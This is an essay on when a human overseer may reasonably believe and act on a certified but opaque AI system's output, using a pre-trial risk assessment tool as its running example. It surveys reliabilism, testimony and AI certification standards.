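# When it is reasonable to defer to a certified AI system whose reasons are hidden

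## The overseer's problem and the terms needed to discuss it

People who oversee AI systems often have to act on an output without knowing how the system arrived at it. A doctor receives a diagnosis, a bank officer a credit score, and a judge an estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Instead of reasons, they may have a certificate in which an independent body states that it tested the system and found it reliable and unbiased. The question of when such a certificate makes it reasonable to believe the output and act on it belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025), blind deference exposes people to hidden biases and errors, while irrational scepticism leads them to reject better judgements in favour of worse ones.

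An officer must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A risk assessment tool has processed the defendant's record and interview answers, and the officer sees only its rating, "high risk", with no reasons. The vendor has supplied a certificate in which an independent body attests that the tool is accurate and unbiased. "Unbiased" has several meanings, and a tool can satisfy one while failing another. The officer has also read the file. The defendant's two arrests are years old, he has never missed a court date, and a letter that arrived this morning offers him a job. Based on the file alone, the officer would release him. Here, an overseer is someone who, like this officer, receives a system's output and has the authority to follow or reject it.

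The officer is invented, but judges do use such tools in pre-trial decisions, and nearly every US state has adopted risk assessment in some form, according to The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained*. The best known tool is COMPAS, a commercial product that sorts people into ten levels of risk. Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* lists levels 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. COMPAS became famous through *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case in which Eric Loomis argued that a court's use of the tool in sentencing him had violated his right to due process.

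### Opacity and its causes

Most of the literature starts from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for scientific computing in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being the person is. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, so the score on the officer's screen may be opaque to the officer but clear to an engineer at the vendor.

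Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys's definition never settles which elements are relevant. If a computation is described only as answers going in and a score coming out, the officer knows every element. Nobody knows all the elements when the description includes each multiplication, but it is doubtful that each multiplication matters. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also treats opacity as a matter of degree. This approach suits the officer's specific problem, which is not knowing which facts about the defendant raised the score, or by how much.

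Reasons can stay hidden because they are too complex to follow. Beisbart compares this to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which required checking more than a thousand configurations, too many for a person to work through by hand in a reasonable time. AI systems add social complexity. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a rescue robot whose AI components may draw on the work of hundreds of developers, with little record of how well each developer checked their work. When complexity hides the reasons, the certifier can't follow the steps any better than the officer can, and has to judge the system largely by how it performs.

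Trade secrecy is different because somebody knows the reasons and declines to share them. *Layered Opacity* (2022) quotes the *Loomis* court as saying that Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, considers it a proprietary instrument and a trade secret. According to Stanford Rewired, the basic inputs are available, but their weights mostly are not. This kind of secrecy is a choice, and Brenner et al. (2020) note that some states instead score people for parole with transparent arithmetic. A vendor can also show a certifier in confidence what it will not show the public.

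Reasons can also be hidden simply because the screen leaves them out. In an example from Schmidt and Blatt, a robot's display reads "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that there is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The vendor could fix some of this with a better display. If the officer's tool is a simple points score, one more screen might remove most of the opacity, but if it is a large neural network, a longer screen might add text without giving the officer much more that they can check.

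### Reliance, trust and deference

To rely on something, such as a chair or a bus, is to act on the assumption that it will work as expected. Most philosophers think trust requires more. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, summarise the common view as reliance plus an "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what this factor is, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out two leading candidates. Annette Baier thinks it is the other party's goodwill, and Katherine Hawley thinks it is a commitment the other party has made. Hawley distinguishes trust from reliance by which reactions to failure are appropriate. If a shelf collapses under a vase, it makes sense to feel disappointed but not betrayed.

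By that test, the officer relies on the tool and may trust the certifier. If the tool is wrong about this defendant, the officer has grounds for disappointment. The officer would have grounds to feel betrayed if the certifier never ran the tests, because it had undertaken to run them. Some philosophers defend trust in AI systems themselves, but the officer's problem arises even if they are wrong, because relying on the tool already needs a justification.

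Deference, which is narrower than reliance, means adopting a conclusion because the source gave it, without having checked the source's reasons. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) quotes C. S. Lewis, who described belief on authority as believing things "because you have been told them by someone you think trustworthy". The officer could rely on the tool without deferring to it, for instance by reading a file twice when the tool says "high risk" and then deciding from the file alone. The officer starts to defer when the label itself changes what he or she thinks about the defendant.

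People routinely defer to a calculator over their own arithmetic. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) explains that this is legitimate because users understand well enough what a calculator does and what it cannot do. The officer doesn't understand the risk tool that well, so the certificate has to make up for it. The officer also already has a view of the case, which makes deference harder to defend than if they had none. Buchak argues in *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority* that deferring can be rational even when the authority's pronouncement goes against one's own reasoning. Much of the dispute is about whether a certified machine can be that kind of authority.

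### Justification and its defeaters

Suppose the tool is reliable, meaning that it tends to give correct outputs in the conditions in which the officer uses it. Does that alone justify the officer in believing "high risk"? Philosophers who study testimony disagree about the same question. They ask whether it is enough "if the testifier is in fact reliable", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* puts it, or whether the hearer must have reasons to think so.

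Schmidt and Blatt use two terms for the two answers. A belief has *external* justification if it came from a process that is in fact reliable, whether or not the believer knows this. It has *internal* justification if the believer has reasons for it and could state them. The officer can have one without the other. If the tool is excellent but the officer has not read the certificate, the officer's belief in the score has external justification only. If the tool is poor and the certifier made an honest mistake, an officer who has read the certificate has internal justification only, and can give a respectable reason for a badly founded belief. The certificate matters so much to overseers because they cannot step outside their own position to see whether a system is reliable, and have to go by the reasons they can get.

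New evidence can take away a justification, and philosophers call such evidence a *defeater*. It works in one of two ways. A rebutting defeater counts against the conclusion, as the job offer does if steady work makes this defendant less likely to offend. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt the source without counting against the conclusion, as when the officer learns that the vendor has altered the tool since the certifier tested it.

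Lange lists four circumstances in which a user should withhold or revisit deference to an AI system, and they fall fairly naturally under these two headings. A question outside the system's validated domain, or evidence of systematic bias or recurring error, undercuts the source. Disagreement from a comparably reliable authority, or an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider, is initially evidence against the conclusion. Opacity causes problems in the last circumstance because it hides what the system considered. The job offer should change the officer's view a good deal if the score didn't account for it, but much less if the score already reflects the defendant's prospects of work. Without a list of inputs, the officer can't even check whether employment is among them, and so can't tell how much of the contrary evidence is new.

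### What stands behind the certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines an attestation as a statement that something has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. A vendor who attests to its own product makes a *declaration*. *Certification* is an attestation by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Tests by an outside consultant whom the vendor controls still count as the vendor's own. *Accreditation* is a third party's attestation that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. People also use "accredited" loosely for a tool that some authority has approved, but in the strict sense the term applies to certifiers and not to risk tools.

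These pieces form a chain that starts with a standard, which sets the requirements. An accreditation body examines the certifiers that want to assess against that standard. BSI, a British certifier, says in *ISO/IEC 42001* that it was the first that UKAS, a British accreditation body, accredited to certify organisations under the international standard for AI management. The certifier then examines a system or its maker and issues the certificate, which the user reads. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, with support from regional groups, according to IAF (2025), the international forum of such bodies. IAF was then about to merge into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which became the single international authority on accreditation on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. So the officer depends on the certifier's tests,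 an accreditor's opinion of the certifier, and other accreditors' opinion of that accreditor, and has probably met none of them.

Every attestation also has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers. A certificate for one version of the tool, or for its use in sentencing, does not automatically extend to the next version or to pre-trial release. The certificate's date also matters, because certifiers can repeat their checks and can suspend or withdraw a certificate. ISO/IEC caution that the assurance from an attestation is not in itself a legal guarantee.

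The officer should also check whether the certifier examined the tool itself (product certification) or the organisation behind it (management-system certification). The main standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, is of the second kind. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), which sets requirements for certifiers, defines an AI management system as the linked elements by which an organisation sets policies and objectives for AI, and the processes to achieve them. These processes include managing data quality and validating algorithms, so the certificate is some evidence of care, but it is weak evidence about any particular score. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certified "organisation" may be a single department. It also explains that a new firm may be able to obtain certification before its business is fully operational, so a vendor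 could in principle hold the certificate before its tool had scored any defendants.

The two kinds of certificate can be used together. ISO/IEC allow a product scheme to draw on a management-system certificate to avoid double testing, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* reports that a working group of certification experts called in 2024 for joint certificates with attributes of both. The officer's certificate attests to accuracy and absence of bias, so it has to be a product certificate or a joint one. A real officer might have to ask which kind a certificate is, since the mark on it may not show this.

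### Believing the score and acting on it

Believing a prediction of "high risk" is separate from deciding to jail the defendant. The officer might believe the prediction and still release the defendant with a duty to report every week, because a risk score doesn't establish how much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted. The officer might also doubt the score and follow it anyway, for example because the office wants similar cases treated alike. Buchak speaks of deference to an authority about what to believe or about what to do, and a certificate of accuracy bears directly only on belief. Where the law requires human oversight, that duty is another consideration in deciding what to do.

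The line between the two is not perfectly clear. In one philosophical example, a driver who wants to deposit a cheque on Friday sees a long queue at the bank, remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays, and goes home. If the deposit matters little, most people would say the driver knows the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, many would say the driver ought to check first, although the evidence is the same. Schmidt and Blatt argue from cases like this that the standard for calling a process reliable rises with the moral stakes. Other philosophers reject the inference and hold that stakes affect only what one should do. If Schmidt and Blatt are right, the same certificate could entitle the officer to believe "high risk" when the consequence is a text message about the court date, but not when it is jail.

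There are three main positions on the officer's case. The first is that the officer may believe the tool without knowing its reasons if it is right often enough. The second is that an officer who cannot examine the tool's record can still be justified in believing it, because the certifier vouches for it. The third is that hidden reasons make deference unreasonable however good the record, at least when so much is at stake for the defendant. Those who accept some deference disagree about how much. Preemptionists hold that an authority's verdict should replace the officer's own reasons, while defenders of the total evidence view, Lange among them, hold that the officer should weigh the two together. Much of this depends on matters of fact. Can a certificate show that a tool is free of the kind of bias that would wrong this defendant? How often are certifiers competent and independent enough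 to be relied on? When officers overrule a tool, do they mostly catch its mistakes or mostly add their own?

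## The view that a reliable system can be believed without its reasons

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) introduces the theory with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert birdwatcher see a bird land on a branch, and both correctly believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert is using a reliable way of identifying birds. Most people would say that only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert couldn't fully describe the mental steps behind it. Applied to the officer's tool, the theory supports believing a "high risk" result without knowing the reasons for it.

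### From Goldman to computational reliabilism

Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version of the theory, process reliabilism, in 1979. It holds that a person's belief is justified if it was formed by a reliable process. This is external justification. The process doesn't have to be infallible, but it must produce a high proportion of true beliefs.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied this theory to computer simulations. A simulation has far too many steps for a person to check, so if justification required checking them, nobody would be justified in believing the results. Their principle, *computational reliabilism*, is that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process.

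They depart from Goldman in one important way. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek think this leaves it unable to explain why scientists spend so much effort testing their programs. They therefore add a requirement. A researcher who treats some method as evidence that a simulation is reliable must have reasons for trusting that method. They discuss four sources of such evidence:

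- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether a result appears in all of them. If it appears in only one, it may be an artefact of that model.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* Methods that have worked tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid methods that have failed.
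- *Expert knowledge.* This is a weak source by itself, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge because they depend on mathematics. Validating the officer's tool would mean comparing its old ratings with what the defendants later did. Each source must itself be reliable, which creates a chain of justifications. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends.

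Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and data handling. The second is scientific practice, meaning how well the system's design draws on established concepts and theories. The third is social assessment, in which other researchers test and debate the outputs. Durán also takes reliability to be a tendency to give correct results, so a good test record is only evidence of it. For example, a tool that got its first fifty defendants right by luck would not be reliable.

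Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Its search method had a good record on this kind of problem (technical performance), and it searched a network of diseases, genes and drugs whose links came from biomedical research (scientific practice). Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team behind the finding largely accepted the warning, and later laboratory tests supported the use of the drug (social assessment). Doctors could learn from this debate, but not from an accuracy figure, for which patients they should accept the system's suggestion.

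Durán acknowledges that the theory has no settled way to weigh the indicators or resolve conflicts between them. This limits its use as a basis for certification, because a certifier has to decide whether a system passes.

### Why reliabilists do without transparency

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that making a system show its reasons only moves the problem of trust to whatever produces those reasons. Suppose an opaque program classifies moles as cancerous or harmless, and a second program produces a heat map of the features that supposedly drove the result. A doctor who uses the heat map has to believe that it correctly represents what the first program did. But the second program may be just as hard to follow, and it may leave out variables that mattered. The doctor therefore needs a reason to trust the second program, and using a third program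 to explain it would raise the same question.

This is a good argument against explanation software added to an opaque system. It doesn't apply to systems that are simple from the start, such as the parole scores that some states calculate with transparent arithmetic. Reliabilists also face a regress, because their tests need justifying too, but they have the advantage that a person can compare predictions with outcomes without following any of the computation. Durán and Jongsma suggest counting transparency as one more indicator of reliability, rather than rejecting it altogether.

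Defenders of opaque systems also point out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. These treatments are justified because they work in practice, and clinical trials can establish that they work without explaining how.

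Plausible explanations have sometimes done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but trials showed that this theory was false. In another case, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the control group. If a doctor rejects a more accurate system for one that is easier to explain, patients may die of errors that the accurate system would have avoided. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes the charge that a preference for interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice", and replies that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes.

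The argument from medicine supports using an opaque tool only if someone has tested it properly on the task people will use it for. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The rating was accurate as a forecast of who would die under the care hospitals usually gave, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who could go home. A pre-trial tool could go wrong in the same way if the defendants it learned from had stayed out of trouble because they were under close supervision.

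Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, examine the parallel between testing drugs and testing machine learning. One relevant difference is that a pill's chemistry stays the same from year to year, while a vendor can change a risk tool and the people it scores can change too.

### An accurate classifier that reliabilists reject

Reliabilists do not necessarily accept a system because it scores high on a test. Durán's chapter uses a system with a very high score as its example of an unreliable one.

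In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. The network's area under the curve was 0.9540, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen "criminal" face above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time. Durán reads the score as about 95% of faces classified correctly, which is a slightly different measure.

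To check whether the network had merely memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang then retrained it with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, so the network had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. Wu and Zhang even announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán argues that a network that classified people as criminals from their facial features gave no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, however accurate it was. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network included neither these nor any theory of why people offend. It did well on technical performance, which is one type of reliability indicator, but had no support from scientific practice, which is another.

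This is in some tension with reliabilism in its original form. If the network would go on sorting people correctly, Goldman's principle seems to imply that its users would be justified in believing it, whether or not it fitted any theory of crime. A reliabilist can avoid this result by denying that the network was reliable. Another classifier, meant to tell huskies from wolves, turned out to be relying on the snow in the background. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences in lighting, angle and clothing, but they may have missed others. Background knowledge is therefore useful to a reliabilist. When nothing known about crime suggests that faces should reveal it, a high score is more likely to come from an irrelevant difference between the photographs, and the pattern will probably disappear in photographs from another source.

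For the officer, then, a certificate that reports only an accuracy figure is incomplete even by reliabilist standards. The officer would also want to know whether the tool's inputs have any sensible connection to missing court or reoffending, and whether anyone outside the vendor has examined the results.

### Rare errors that are very serious

Reliabilism takes into account how often a system is wrong, but not how bad each error is. Two tools could each misjudge two defendants in a hundred, with one erring only in borderline cases and the other sometimes rating a person with a spotless record as extremely dangerous. Few people would trust these tools equally, even though they are equally reliable.

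*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports a 2020 talk by Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of opacity. Humphreys argued that one sufficiently egregious error can stop us treating a system as reliable, even if it is too rare to affect the overall error rate. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and the software tried to store its horizontal velocity in a space too small for the number. The rocket began to break up about 37 seconds after launch and destroyed itself.

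Durán's answer depends on why the error happened. If it was a random glitch, users were unlucky and can keep their opinion of the system. To find out, they can run the system again under similar conditions, and if the same error comes back, it is almost certainly systematic. For systematic errors Durán has several further conditions:

- If circumstances have changed, users should suspend their trust for the new circumstances only. A face recognition system that someone tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks, but this is no reason to doubt it on uncovered faces.
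- If users were relying on the wrong indicator, and a better one is available that would undermine their belief in the output, they have to switch to it. Someone who trusted Wu and Zhang's network for its accuracy should give up that trust on learning what criminologists know about the causes of crime.
- If nobody had thought of the relevant check, the wider community has to catch the error. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Doctors could have found the mistake by checking her medical history.

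The test for random glitches won't help the officer much, because many scoring tools give the same result every time they receive the same data. Rerunning them would repeat the error. The other conditions are sensible, but they only work if somebody notices that something is wrong. If the officer jails a defendant because of a mistaken "high risk" score, nobody will find out whether he would have come back to court.

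Durán concedes that the conditions probably don't cover every case, and that relying on debate among experts returns part of the work to humans. But Durán suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide, and this seems right. If one terrible mistake were enough to disqualify a source, we could not believe experienced doctors or judges either. The objection does show that an overall error rate is too little information, so a certifier should also describe the worst errors.

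### Reliable over which cases?

A tool is reliable only over some range of cases, and whether it is reliable can depend entirely on which range is considered. Suppose that a face classifier correctly classifies 95% of people with convictions and 95% of people without them. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have convictions, it will correctly flag 95 of those 100 and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Of the 590 people it flags, only 95, or about 16%, have convictions.

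A person who believes one of the classifier's "criminal" results may or may not be using a reliable process, depending on how we describe the process. Believing whatever the classifier outputs gives the right answer for 95% of the town, but believing it when it outputs "criminal" gives the right answer only 16% of the time. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and it arises because every belief is an instance of many types of process.

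Durán also concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Durán reports that it had some success in the United States, although critics thought IBM had exaggerated this. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that reliabilists can't measure reliability over all possible inputs, because AI systems are typically reliable over a substantial local range and unreliable beyond it. But it is hard to say how narrow the range should be. The officer could ask how well the tool does on all defendants, on defendants in this county, or on defendants in this county whose arrests are all several years old. If the officer keeps narrowing the range, it eventually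 contains only this defendant. The tool is then 100% reliable if it is right about him and 0% reliable if it is wrong, so "reliable" means only "correct". *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that one proposed statistical rule for choosing the range either gives no definite answer or likewise makes reliability either 100% or 0%.

This problem is less serious for reliabilists in practice than the theory suggests. The officer doesn't need the one true range. It would help a great deal to know that the tool does well on some group that includes this defendant, and that nobody has found a narrower group, also including him, on which it does badly. A certificate's scope can state the group, but a vendor that pays for certification has an incentive to choose a scope in which its tool looks good. When the tool is opaque, it is also hard to guess which narrower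 groups to test.

### Whether reliability is enough for moral decisions

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism as an account of when to believe a model, and they think many demands for explanations are misplaced if the purpose is to justify belief. But they argue that reliability can't provide *moral* justification for decisions with serious consequences, which requires that the person affected can contest the decision and that somebody is accountable for it. A prisoner whose sentence is longer because of a risk score can't offer the model extenuating circumstances. They recommend a moral "wrapper" of human procedures that would allow people to challenge the model's outputs, together with regular checks that the model still fits the population it serves.

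Reliabilists can agree with nearly all of this. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor can be justified in trusting a result without being justified in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that predicts which premature babies will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and are trying to be safe, so doctors can't decide what to do from the prediction alone.

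Part of the complaint also has little to do with opacity. Smart and colleagues point out that a risk model generalises from groups, so it can't show why a particular person is likely to be arrested again. The same is true of a score that anyone could add up by hand. Opacity does, however, prevent the defendant from disputing an input he doesn't know about. But the reliabilist reply assumes that believing can be cleanly separated from acting, which is doubtful if Schmidt and Blatt are right that higher moral stakes raise the standard for calling a process reliable.

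### The comparison with instruments

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, can't be believed on the same grounds as a thermometer. People believe thermometers without knowing any physics, so believing a reliable AI system can seem like common sense too. Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these networks, but not for any of the familiar reasons.

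A thermometer works because heat makes mercury expand. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't understand how their lenses magnified, but light passed through the glass in the same way regardless, so they could rely on a telescope once they knew the conditions in which it worked. No similar physical process connects the defendant to the score. A deep learning model's output is a mathematical function of the data someone enters, and no law of nature makes that function match how people behave. The comparison with aspirin has the same problem, because aspirin has a stable physical effect whether or not anyone understands it.

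Like a deep network, a computer simulation has no direct physical connection to its subject. But its designers start from equations and methods they understand, and they know when these apply. Nobody can state the principles a deep network has learned, or say where they stop working.

Believing a deep network also differs from believing an expert, because nobody has checked any reasons the network may have for its outputs. A physicist can reasonably accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because somebody has checked the proof.

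This leaves the track record, which Duede argues isn't enough by itself. Engineers can train several networks that do equally well on the same test but behave quite differently in use. Unusual cases can also be much more common in the world than in the test data. Since nobody can inspect a network's principles, it is hard to predict which networks will be reliable in use.

Most of Duede's argument doesn't apply if the officer's tool is a simple points score. If the tool is a deep network, the natural response is to test it more, in the place where officers will use it, and to keep testing. Duede sees promise in methods that study networks by experiment, much as scientists study natural phenomena, though these methods are still immature.

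Duede asks what would justify scientists in believing that the network is reliable. A follower of Goldman can simply reply that process reliabilism never required that belief, and that scientists are justified in believing the network's outputs if it is in fact reliable. This reply is consistent, but it exposes the view's main weakness.

### When the overseer can't tell

Suppose officers in two counties see "high risk" on identical screens and believe it. One county's tool is reliable and the other's is not, although nobody has noticed. According to process reliabilism, the first officer's belief is justified and the second's is not, even though they have the same information and have reasoned about it in the same way. Process reliabilism may fairly describe which officer is better placed, but neither officer can tell whether their own tool is the reliable one.

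Computational reliabilism comes closer to solving this, since Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting the methods that show a simulation to be reliable. But they were writing about researchers, who can run a validation test or understand a report of one. Durán acknowledges that people can't always access the indicators of reliability. The officer usually has neither the test data nor the training to judge it and, unlike the expert birdwatcher, can't point to years of successful identifications. Schmidt and Blatt revise reliabilism for this kind of user. Any reason the officer has to think the tool is reliable will probably have to come from someone who has tested it.

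## The view that a trusted certifier supplies the justification

An officer who can't examine a risk tool can still take the word of someone who has. Philosophers call this learning from *testimony*, which includes textbooks and strangers' directions as well as the word of witnesses in court. Schmidt and Blatt treat certificates as testimony from expert institutions. On their view, the officer can be justified in believing a score without knowing the reasons behind it, because the certifier's word is a different kind of reason to believe it.

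### Depending on what other people know

John Hardwig started much of the modern debate with a 1985 paper, *Epistemic Dependence*. He argued that if a patient has good reasons to think that a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, then the patient has good reasons to believe the diagnosis, even without knowing what the doctor's reasons are. One of his examples was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Nobody would know the paper's result if knowing it required having all the evidence for it.

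Such dependence means relying on people's honesty as well as their skill, because a scientist who can't check a colleague's work can't easily tell whether the colleague made it up. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, quotes Hardwig's later claim that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". She adds that scientists don't trust one another blindly. They train newcomers, review each other's papers and keep records that other experts can check.

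The patient's doctor has reasons for the diagnosis itself, whereas the officer's certifier has test results, which are reasons to think that the tool usually works. The certifier knows nothing about this defendant. Hardwig's principle therefore justifies the officer only in believing that the tool is reliable, and the officer has to infer from this that the tool is right about the defendant.

The officer also needs some way to tell a good certifier from a bad one. Goldman considered a similar problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five sources of evidence:

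- *The experts' arguments.* A novice may not understand them, but may notice that one expert answers objections and the other avoids them.
- *Agreement from other experts.*
- *Appraisals by experts who judge other experts.* These include formal credentials such as degrees and licences.
- *Interests and biases.* An expert who gains from a particular answer is less believable when giving it.
- *Track records.*

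Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse occurs on the predicted day.

Suppose a university team publishes a study finding that the officer's tool is biased against young defendants, while the certifier maintains that it is unbiased. The officer is in the position of Goldman's novice. She can find out who paid for each piece of work, whether the certifier has replied to the study, and whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier. She can also see whether other experts take a side, but Goldman warned that extra experts add little if they would have agreed whatever the truth was. A second certifier's opinion is useful evidence if it ran its own tests, but not if it only read the first certifier's report. The certifier's track record is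 hard to get, because officers seldom hear how its earlier tools performed.

### Schmidt and Blatt's argument

Schmidt and Blatt begin by revising computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek describe a computation as reliable or unreliable, but justification is needed for a person's belief, which also depends on how that person reads the output. Reliability therefore belongs to the human and the system together.

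Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot that the KIARA project is developing for emergencies such as a suspected dirty bomb. A police officer steers the robot through a building and sees an automatically generated map of the radiation inside. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so it may miss other contamination in a laboratory. It also can't show alpha or beta rays that gamma rays mask. An operator who knows these limits will be careful about areas that look safe, but one who doesn't may send people into them. Whether the map is part of a reliable process can therefore depend on what the operator knows about it.

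Schmidt and Blatt hold that the process must be more reliable when the moral stakes are higher, and that a single accuracy figure may not be enough to show that a system meets the required threshold. False alarms and missed dangers may need separate limits, and so may errors about different social groups. Schmidt and Blatt also think the user needs a more elaborate justification when the stakes are higher.

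The officer now has to find out how often people in that job reach true beliefs with the tool, how often they err in each direction, and whether this is good enough for decisions about jail. Few officers could do this research. They could ask an expert, but non-experts are not very good at choosing experts, and individual experts vary. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that users need institutions to do this work. Certifiers apply recognised standards, test systems in standardised ways and work under constant scrutiny from other experts. Schmidt and Blatt think users are justified in trusting certifiers in most cases, at least in liberal democracies.

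Schmidt and Blatt add the condition that developers must give the certifier a *construction model*, which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about them. A certifier can use it to see where to look for errors, though it provides much less than full transparency. The robot's construction model would include the limits of the radiation map, and the certifier could then check that operators learn about them in training. Schmidt and Blatt also suggest that certifiers run something like clinical trials in some cases.

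A construction model could contain the whole calculation for a points score, but only the training data and the design for a neural network.

The argument implies that certifiers can't just test the software. A certificate for the officer's tool should rest partly on evidence about officers, including what they take "high risk" to mean and whether they know what the tool leaves out. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, criticizes current evaluations for concentrating on model outputs and benchmarks and neglecting what happens when people use the systems.

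The weakest step is the claim that users are usually justified in trusting certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt support it by arguing that liberal democracies protect free speech, so people can expose certifiers that behave badly. They doubt that trust in certifiers would be reasonable without such public scrutiny. But free speech only helps if critics have something to examine. If the vendor shows the construction model to the certifier in confidence, nobody outside can tell whether the certifier missed a problem in it. Critics could still compare the tool's ratings with court records, if the courts release them. Finding out whether scrutiny works requires looking at the record of actual certifiers.

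### Explanations that come with the certificate

A certificate that reports only a pass gives the officer little help in deciding when to be careful. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that doctors who use opaque systems need an *institutional explanation*, an account of why the people who designed and deployed the system deserve to be relied on. Giving this account doesn't require anyone to explain individual outputs. It covers the designers' aims, how they worked with the doctors who would use the system, what they did to avoid bias, where the system works badly, and when somebody will next audit it.

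Theunissen and Browning describe a cancer patient, a friend of one of them, who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. An AI system predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to agree. But they couldn't tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was best at, or when anyone had last evaluated it. They had deferred to the system without being able to say why it deserved their deference. An officer who can't answer similar questions about a risk tool is in the same position.

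An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from Epic, a medical software company, to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors had so little else to go on. Eight months later the virus and the patients had changed, and doctors knew much more, so it was no longer reasonable to rely on the model without testing it. A certificate for a risk tool can go out of date in the same way, for instance if the county changes whom it arrests.

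They also borrow a point from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum about consent forms. Patients agree to surgery because they already trust medicine, with its long training, licensing boards and professional codes, and the form would achieve little without that trust. Accuracy scores likewise persuade only people who have grounds to trust whoever produced them. This is a problem for AI certification because it is much younger than medicine. The international standard for AI management dates only from 2023, so the history of AI certification can't yet give people much reason to trust a certificate issued under it.

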